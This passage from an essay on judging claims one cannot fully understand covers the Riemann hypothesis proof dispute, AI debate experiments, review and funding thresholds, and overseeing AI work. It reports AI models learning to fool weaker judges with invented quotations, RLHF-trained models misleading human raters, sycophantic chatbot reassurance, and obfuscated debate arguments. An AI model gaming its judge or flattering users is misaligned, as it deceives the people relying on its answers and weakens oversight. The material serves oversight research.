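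De Branges thanks the seminar there in *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*. One member, E. G. Emel'ianov, spent three weeks before the visit presenting an earlier paper by de Branges to the others. Emel'ianov was the first to confirm the proof, and he found a version that required no knowledge of the functional analysis behind it. Milin and a colleague accepted the proof in that form. De Branges succeeded because someone restated his argument for judges who lacked his framework, not because anyone reassessed his record.

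After 1984 de Branges's record included a famous success. The London Review of Books' *The strange case of Louis de Branges* reports that in April 2004 he posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working on it for 25 years. He was convinced that a proof would come from his own specialty, in which he was the acknowledged expert. Purdue News reported that his latest attempts had been neither peer reviewed nor accepted for publication, and mathematicians never accepted them. A published paper had given counterexamples to conditions from which he had hoped to derive the hypothesis. In 2008 he posted another claimed proof of the invariant subspace conjecture. Even if the Riemann hypothesis is true, that wouldn't make his argument for it sound.

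A novice who judged him by his latest big result would have doubted him in 1984, when he was right, and believed him in 2004, when he was probably wrong. The whole record is a better guide. Suppose one in four of a mathematician's major claims holds up. Their next claim deserves far more attention than one from the 1-in-1,000 class, but nobody should believe it before specialists have read it.

Track records in pure mathematics also lack the advantage that Goldman values in them, which is that laypeople can eventually check some expert claims for themselves, as when a predicted eclipse occurs. Laypeople can't check a proof this way. They know that de Branges failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1984 only because other mathematicians say so, which makes his record another case of agreement among experts.

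### An attempt to refute the Riemann proof

In November 2026, laypeople faced a choice between rival claims about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made the proof with the AI model Claude. The day he released it, a critic from outside number theory announced a potentially fatal flaw, and three days later posted a preprint saying that the code did not prove the hypothesis. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) found that several accounts with more than 150,000 followers each had shared one of the critic's posts. Gary Marcus, a prominent academic sceptic of AI, also helped to spread the critic's claims.

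Some of Goldman's sources pointed against the proof. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the day before the announcement. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive. The base rate was also poor. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong, though few come from serious number theorists like Alpöge. Alpöge had also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he called that figure a joke on 23 November and that the real length is about 60,000. His exaggeration about something as easy to understand as a page count gives novices a reason to doubt the claims they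 can't check.

But the case for the proof did not depend on Alpöge's word. Anyone with a powerful enough computer and several hours could compile the code, and at least one person livestreamed doing so. The critic's preprint disputed whether the code proved the right theorem, which compiling it does not show. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had addressed this two days before the preprint appeared. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A layperson couldn't judge the preprint's technical argument but could see that the people who maintain Lean had checked the disputed point and published their method.

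The independence of the opinions and checks mattered more than how many there were. People who share a criticism because it suits their view of AI would share it whether or not it was right, so their reposts add almost nothing to the critic's own opinion. Dozens of people compiled the code, which is good evidence that Alpöge had released what he described, but a bug in Lean could have misled all of them. Several checking programs that third parties had written in different programming languages gave better protection against such a bug. Claude had written one of the other checkers, so a layperson worried about Anthropic's interests could reasonably have given that one less weight.

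A layperson could also have miscounted the experts by taking the Association for Human Mathematics to be siding with the critic. About three hours before the Lean communities' statement, the association's *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty" that the proof was correct. The association alleged no error. It mainly objected that nobody understood the proof or could take responsibility for it.

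The speed of the attempted refutation wasn't suspicious in itself. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis also appeared on 20 November, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. On the first day, a layperson would have been wise to wait before judging. By the next evening, the evidence strongly favoured Alpöge's proof, which is correct.

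### Debates between AI systems

Goldman's novice has to work with whatever exchange the experts happen to have. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed designing the exchange to favor the truth. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

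Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a long piece of software. One system writes it, and another says that a function gives the wrong result. The first defends the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, saying that the standard library it uses doesn't behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version. A person can look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

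Irving and his co-authors also proved a theorem about this method. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes it, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can decide any question in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, working out who should win a board game from a given position may mean searching an enormous number of possible games. But if two perfect players play one game from that position, the judge only has to look at the final position to see who should win.

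Debaters likewise follow a single path through an argument. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and the argument is ten levels deep, there are ten billion claims at the bottom, but the judge rules on only one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very few are enough even for complex problems. These results assume that the debaters find the best moves and that the judge makes no mistake at the end.

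### How accurate the judges are

Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question that system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges do worse with a consultant than with debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

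In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more, but the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden texts the same year, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take these results to suggest that part of the benefit came from quoting hidden evidence rather than from better checking. This distinction matters for a judge who has the whole manuscript and still can't follow it.

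Later experiments looked at what judges already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, using judges with differing prior beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements about unfamiliar science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again:

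| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People started below the 50% that guessing would give because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of them, but an individual judge still ended only about eight points above chance. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was small enough to be random variation, but Gemma's was not.

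Carro and colleagues also found that discussion after a debate did not make groups of people more accurate. In panels of three copies of one AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three AI models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. These juries have the problem Goldman described, since a second opinion with the same blind spots adds little.

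Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate works. A strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five model pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no clear difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal after one independent critique added no measurable benefit.

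Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate may mislead people less. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of that gap may come from differences between the stories. Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their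 choice.

An AI system in training has many thousands of attempts to discover what sways its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its answers. The trained model soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained fake remarks attributed to the judge or a critic. When the researchers had the same model also play a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers set the reward.

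The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer, because in early runs it won almost every time by writing at length. That limit leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. The researchers could also check the judge's answers against an answer key, which nobody has for a new theory.

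### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate has a further weakness even if the judge can't be fooled by rhetoric. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in practice debates. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the honest debater can't find the false one, even when both know there must be one.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it isn't. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which may be far beyond both debaters. If the rules require the opponent to pick the false claim, the opponent will probably lose. The judge could run the quick test here, but a judge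 of a new theory usually has no such test. That judge also can't rule for anyone who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say that about a correct argument.

As one remedy, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed in 2024 that debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. An honest debater can then win without impossible calculations, but the approach gives up the main advantage of debate, which was that nobody had to write everything out.

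In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later remedy, one debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low. In the example, if each range is equally likely to contain the smallest factor, the estimator can give each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't reliably pick a wrong estimate, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

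The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only with what the researchers call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error. A long chain of reasoning can easily be unstable. If a proof has 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 37%. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. The author of a correct 300-page proof might therefore lose such a debate, unless someone found a more stable way to break the argument into parts.

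## Setting the bar and dividing scarce attention

Even after reading the manuscript, testing what can be tested and comparing the experts, a judge can usually only estimate the probability that the work is sound. Suppose the referee gives the 300-page proof a 10% chance. Whether that is enough depends on what the judge has to decide and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Where to set the bar

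Let p be the probability that the work is sound, C_FA the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. A judge who accepts the work is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C_FA. The expected cost of rejecting is p × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when p × C_FR is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If a false acceptance and a false rejection do equal harm, the bar for accepting a claim is a 50% probability that it is correct. The bar rises to 95% if a false acceptance does 19 times as much harm as a false rejection, and falls to 5% if the ratio is reversed. Only the ratio matters, so the judge doesn't have to measure the harm of either mistake separately.

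The judge can also look further before deciding, which is worthwhile when:

p × value of a find > cost of looking

If a sound proof is worth 5,000 hours of specialists' time and 1 in 1,000 submitted proofs is sound, a judge can justify spending up to five hours on each. If a reading would recognize only 80% of the sound ones, the limit falls to four hours. This is the same rule in another form. When a look takes c hours and a find is worth V hours, looking in vain wastes c hours and failing to look at sound work loses V − c, so the bar for looking is a probability of c/V.

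Publishing, funding and acting on a claim need different bars because mistakes have different consequences. The ratios below are only illustrations:

| Decision | Cost of a false acceptance | Cost of a false rejection | Ratio | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a small exploratory grant | The grant | A find worth 20 grants, less the grant | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Publish in a journal | Readers rely on a false result until someone refutes it | Readers wait until another journal takes the paper | 1 : 1 | 50% |
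| Replace a treatment that works | Patients get worse care | Patients wait for better care | 19 : 1 | 95% |

The Greek authorities had good reason not to approve Lykoudis's ulcer pill on the evidence he had. Running the trial he proposed should have required much less evidence, because everyone would have learned something from it.

Acting on a claim doesn't always require the highest standard of evidence. In the 1840s, one of Vienna's two maternity clinics had about 62 more deaths per 1,000 births than the other. A doctor who gave Semmelweis only a 10% chance of closing that gap with hand-washing could still expect it to save about six lives per 1,000 births, for the price of some chlorine solution.

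Judges may set the bar too high because people blame them for accepting bad work but seldom learn of the good work they rejected. Buchanan's *In search of the black swans* reports a remedy from Eric Weinstein, a mathematical physicist at a hedge fund. A theory's critics would have to back their verdicts with a financial contract that pays them if the theory is forgotten and pays its proponents if it succeeds. But Weinstein suggests settling the contract by citations, which critics can influence. Most proponents of heterodox theories would also lose their money.

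### A filter with two stages

Suppose 10,000 manuscripts arrive and 10 are sound. A quick screen passes 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. Reviewers then pass 80% of the remaining sound manuscripts and 2% of the remaining unsound ones. The lower half of the table shows what happens when ten times as many unsound manuscripts arrive and nothing else changes.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
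|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts received | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the screen | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| After review | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| **Ten times the unsound work** | 10 | 99,900 | 0.01% |
| After the screen | 9 | 4,995 | 0.2% |
| After review | 7 | 100 | 7% |

In the original case, reviewers read about 509 of the 10,000 manuscripts. The screen rejects one of the ten sound papers and review rejects two more, leaving seven. After the increase, seven sound papers still pass, but so do about 100 unsound ones, and reviewers have to read about 5,000 manuscripts. A paper that passes now has a 7% chance of being sound, down from 42%, even though no reviewer has become less careful.

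If the reviewers can still read only 509 manuscripts and choose them at random, they will find fewer than one sound paper on average. The journal could instead tighten the screen to pass only 0.5% of unsound work, which would bring the number to read back to about 500. But a stricter screen also rejects more sound work. If it passed 60% of sound manuscripts instead of 90%, about five of the ten would get through both stages.

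Language models can both increase the number of unsound manuscripts and weaken the screen. If better prose helped 20% of unsound manuscripts past the screen instead of 5%, reviewers would face about 20,000. A limit on submissions per author, like arXiv's, reduces the reading without requiring anyone to recognize good work, but it also delays productive authors.

### Recovering rejected work

A community can also make false rejections less harmful. If readers can still find a rejected paper, a later judge can correct the mistake, so a journal can set a stricter bar with less risk. Heegner's proof was in print, so Stark could compare it with his own 15 years later. An open archive can keep papers that journals reject available in the same way, if people in other fields can search it.

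Appeals recover work sooner but take more of the reviewers' time. In the original example, reviewers reject about two sound manuscripts and 490 unsound ones. If every rejected author appeals and the new reviewers are as accurate as the old ones, they will recover one or two sound papers and let through ten more unsound ones. That nearly doubles the reading for a much poorer return than the first review. Appeals are a better use of time if the author must identify a specific mistake in the review, as Dilworth tried to do in his dispute with Dudley.

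Citation records give some idea of how often published work recovers from neglect. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and then suddenly attracts a lot of attention. Van Raan, who introduced the term in 2004, summarizes his original findings in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). For papers in a deep sleep, with very few citations, the chance of waking falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer, but length matters less for papers in a lighter sleep. Strong awakenings are much rarer than mild ones.

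Van Raan had to choose how long and how deeply a paper must sleep to count as a sleeping beauty. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided such cut-offs with a score called the beauty coefficient, B. On a graph of a paper's yearly citations, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual citations from the height of the line and divide the result by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of these numbers. A paper with no citations for ten years and then a peak of 20 scores 90. A paper that reaches the same peak after 40 years without citations scores 390.

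The researchers calculated B for 22.4 million papers and found no gap in scores between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%, and about 318 put it in the top 1,000. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, the method Ginsparg used to map fringe papers, began rising sharply in 2002. About 80% of the top 1,000 received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so the people who eventually need a paper may work outside the field in which it was judged.

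We can learn little from these figures about how often rejected manuscripts recover, because all of the papers had been published. The researchers also left out papers that nobody had cited, which made up more than a third of the 35 million in the database. Some of the sleeping beauties were never really neglected. Within months, Niels Bohr published a reply to the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned quantum mechanics, yet that paper is 14th on the list and supposedly slept until 1994. Papers can recover very late, as Pearson's did after a century, but such a long delay is a large part of the harm a false rejection does.

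### Drawing lots

Grant committees often can't rank proposals reliably near the cut-off. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study of 2,705 applications, 620 of which were successful. The study estimated that 59% of the successful applications would sometimes have failed with different reviewers, and that only 9% of all applications would have succeeded every time.

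Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that reviewers identify the best applications and a lottery choose among them. A lottery has a likelihood ratio of 1, because sound and unsound proposals are equally likely to win. It therefore selects as well as reviewers do where their ranking is noise, and it saves them from arguing over small differences. But it can't fund a breakthrough that reviewers have placed below the threshold for entry.

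Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded small research grants by a draw among applicants who pass a quality threshold. About 60% pass, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share of awards that went to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change seems to come from who applied and not from the draw. One aim was to reduce the assessors' workload, but the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to compare the resulting research.

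A draw may also save applicants time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) uses a mathematical model in which researchers compete through the effort they put into proposals. When few can win, the effort they need to stand out approaches the value of the research. In a lottery, they only have to qualify for the draw. The theory is plausible, but the paper reports no known real-world comparison of the two systems at the time.

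*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects to giving every proposal above the threshold the same chance, because a weaker proposal can then win while a clearly better one loses. A funder can reduce this problem by accepting the clear winners and drawing lots only among proposals that reviewers can't confidently rank.

A German foundation for innovation in higher education holds its lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, report that the foundation received 6,033 short project descriptions in 2024 and drew 500 by lot. Those applicants could write full proposals, and reviewers chose 152. The researchers estimate that the process cost €4.19 million in working time, 68% less than if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. That estimate relies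 on people's own reports of how many hours they worked and whether they would have applied without a lottery. Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred.

This saving has a serious drawback if one idea is far better than the rest, because more than nine in ten eligible applicants lost the draw before any reviewer had considered their idea. A lottery-first scheme therefore suits a funder with many projects of similar value better than one searching for a single breakthrough.

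### Money set aside for unusual proposals

A funder that wants breakthroughs can also reserve part of its budget for proposals that an ordinary committee would probably reject. Buchanan compares this to venture capital, where investors lose money on most companies and make it back on a few. A grant that might lead to a discovery worth 1,000 times its cost needs only a 0.1% chance of success to break even on average. But almost any applicant can promise such a discovery, so the funder still has to judge whether the promised value is realistic.

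The Villum Experiment, run by the Danish foundation Villum Fonden, uses anonymous proposals. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members rate each proposal independently, and each reviewer has one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives such a vote, because it says the consensus by which panels usually decide may exclude breakthrough ideas that look unripe or naive at first. In interviews described in *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, 24 of the programme's grantees said that mainstream funding was conservative. The interviews are poor evidence about whether the programme picks better research, since everyone interviewed had won a grant from it.

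Other funders combine a reserved budget with a lottery. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Experiment!* scheme funded 183 bold ideas out of 5,051 applications and added a partial lottery in 2017. According to the foundation, evaluators who interviewed grantees and examined the scheme's awards concluded that the lottery suited research meant to break new ground. That evidence can't show what the rejected applicants would have discovered. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (2026) describes small grants for radical basic research, which the fund awards through double-blind review and a partial lottery.

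Wang tested the idea behind the decisive vote, also called a golden ticket, on 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024 and whose later history was available. The study compared several ways of choosing additional papers each year, equal in number to 10% of that year's acceptances. One was to take the papers with the best average scores, and another was to favour papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score.

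Papers with the best average review scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with a lone enthusiast, which did about as well as papers picked by lottery. This fits the finding that peer reviewers disagree no more about novel work than about ordinary work. It also suggests that a funder with some extra money should usually fund the runners-up first. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute once did this, and the 165 grants that had missed its usual cut-off had about as much citation impact per dollar as the 458 that had met it.

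Still, this doesn't fully test the golden ticket. A reviewer with only one decisive vote has to choose which proposal to use it on, and that choice may contain information that a high score doesn't. Wang also compared average outcomes, but a fund for radical ideas may be worthwhile if it finds one great discovery among many failures. About 30% of the rejected papers had no verifiable citation record, so the comparison may leave out papers that disappeared after rejection.

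### Why some people should pursue unlikely ideas

The benefit of having one more person work on an idea depends partly on how many people are already working on it and how many are working on its rivals. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a community can do worse when all its members choose the most promising approach than when some pursue alternatives. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had good reasons to doubt continental drift, but Kitcher thinks it was useful that a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing it.

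Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. He supposes that a method used by n people has a P × (1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success. P is the chance the method approaches as more people use it, and k sets how quickly it gets there. Each new worker adds less than the one before. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed.

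Suppose there are 40 chemists, P is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and k is 0.1 for both. The chance that somebody finds the structure is then:

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 59% |
| 30 | 10 | 76% |
| 23 | 17 | 79% |

The last row is the best possible split. Chemists who each choose the better method end up in the top row. Chemists who each want a prize get most of the way to the best split, without changing their minds about which method is more promising. If everyone whose method succeeds has an equal chance of the prize, people will leave the crowded method until switching no longer helps them. With these numbers they stop at 30 and 10, where each person has about a 1.9% chance of winning.

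This doesn't work if a method needs many people before it makes any progress, because a chemist who switches alone gains almost nothing. Everyone may then stay with X-rays. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole team at once. An outsider with a new framework is in the same position as the lone chemist, and may need a funder to pay for the first few colleagues.

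Kitcher's model also assumes that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how likely each is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, removed those assumptions in a simulation with 500 scientists and two projects. With full information, enough scientists chose the harder project. When they could see only what nearby colleagues were doing, too many chose the easier one, and when they could see only a very short distance, nobody chose the harder one. Differing opinions about how hard the projects were also led some scientists to choose badly. Muldoon and Weisberg still think that the scientific community should spread its effort across projects, but doubt that competition for credit is enough to make this happen.

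The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled a related danger, that a community may drop a good idea after bad luck. In his model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works 50.1% of the time. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, shares the results with some colleagues and updates by Bayes' rule. If early results for the new treatment happen to be poor and everyone sees them, all the doctors may go back to the old one, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

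In Zollman's model, doctors who shared results with only two neighbours were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better treatment, because a few of them kept using the new one long enough for good results to outweigh poor early ones. Stubbornness had a similar effect, but a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected could stay divided for too long. Zollman therefore favoured temporary diversity of opinion.

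His historical example was the stomach bacterium. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and on the usual account this led researchers to abandon the idea that an infection caused ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, dispute that Palmer's study was so crucial, and argue that the case doesn't show that sharing results too freely does harm.

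The benefit of limited communication also depends heavily on the model's parameters. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other values. In a group of ten, if the new treatment worked 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, the advantage of sharing with only two neighbours was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% there was no advantage. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which simulated learning on a network of real contacts between people, also found that the results were sensitive to the parameters.

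Even where isolation helped, learning could be very slow. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, a fully connected community found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Doctors with two neighbours each always found it, but needed 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and her colleagues also found that isolation mattered less when each doctor treated more patients per round, because large samples are less likely to mislead. A funder who fears that bad luck will lead people to abandon a good idea can therefore pay for larger trials, or pay a few people to keep testing the idea, without hiding results from anyone.

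## Overseeing AI work beyond the judge's understanding

Journals and funders mostly judge human authors, whose work other specialists can usually follow with enough effort. An AI system that knows more than its overseer may produce correct work that nobody can follow in the time available. An overseer who rejects all such work gets little from the system beyond what people could have done themselves, but one who accepts it all will sometimes act on a persuasive mistake. The threshold for accepting work still depends on how bad each error would be, but the overseer also has to estimate how likely the work is to be sound, and experience with human authors is a poor guide to that.

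### How an AI system differs from a human author

AI can produce far more work than human mathematicians can. A mathematician might write one 300-page proof in several years, whereas OpenAI released 722 papers at once in October 2026. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of accepting any given wrong argument. If the overseer keeps asking for new arguments and reads 100 wrong ones, the chance of accepting at least one is about 63%.

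Training can have a similar effect, because developers train many systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. Training makes mistakes rarer if raters recognize them, but a mistake they can't recognize earns the same reward as a correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. After training on human approval, the model was no more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

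*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems may also make mistakes that no human author would. In its hypothetical example, an AI agent writes a test for whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers know roughly where human authors make mistakes, and few would think to check a file name.

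Other differences help the overseer. Scholze and Stix had one week with Mochizuki, but an AI system can answer thousands of questions about the same argument. The overseer can also put a question to a fresh copy of the system that hasn't seen the earlier answers. If the copies contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the copies have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes.

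An overseer can also test the same AI system many times, whereas nobody could have asked Heegner to prove 300 other theorems to establish his reliability. If a system solves 300 randomly chosen problems of some kind without a mistake, its error rate on such problems is probably below 1%, since a system with a higher rate would solve all 300 correctly less than 5% of the time. The result is little evidence of its reliability on other kinds of problems.

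### Discoveries made with chatbots

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number π in simple terms. He spent about 300 hours over the next three weeks talking with it, The New York Times reported that August. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he wrote to warn government agencies. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him every time. He stopped believing it after describing the work to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

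Brooks was right to ask for criticism, but he asked a source that would probably have praised the idea whether or not it was sound. Such praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even fifty rounds of it add no evidence that the idea is sound.

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It arises partly because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Brooks's conversation began after the withdrawal, so the problem had not been solved.

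Long conversations can make sycophancy worse, because a model tends to continue in the manner of its earlier replies. When the newspaper gave parts of Brooks's conversation to Gemini and another chatbot, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had probably given him a better answer the first time because it had not seen that conversation, not because it was a better judge of mathematics.

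Advice written in 2025 for people who believe they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot's help recommends starting a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off, presenting the work as someone else's, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give the verdict. Taking a critical verdict back to the original chatbot is a mistake, because that chatbot may explain the criticism away.

Asking an AI model to assess the work is quick but unreliable. When one person submitted an essay arguing that ageing is largely a side effect of suppressing cancer, Gemini praised it highly, while Claude gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 out of 10 for novelty. Another user found that a model ranked a long AI-written text above several admired essays, but classed the same text as crank work when asked to filter for cranks.

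The second recommended check is to state a prediction that existing theories don't make, publish it in advance and run the experiment. A confirmed prediction is much stronger evidence than any chatbot's opinion, for the reasons that helped Shechtman. But the check doesn't suit pure mathematics, and a strict version would have counted against Darwin, whose theory first earned support by explaining facts that biologists already knew. An author whose work passes both checks should write the shortest clear account possible and ask specialists for comments.

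Nobody has counted how many people have had an experience like Brooks's, but a count of invented references gives some idea of how much unchecked AI text reaches the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that matched no known work. The papers came from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some real references also fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the study counted only the increase over the rate before language models came into wide use. It estimates that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

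Most of the invented references were spread across many papers, with only one or two in each, so banning a few careless authors would not remove them. About 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In a sample of biology preprints that journals later published, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Editors and referees who miss errors this easy to check probably also miss many that take expertise to find.

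### Move 37

Overseers can also be wrong to reject an AI system's work. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals thought gave away too much territory. Based on its model of human play, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose the move. Commentators first took it for a mistake, and a human supervisor with a veto might well have blocked it. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

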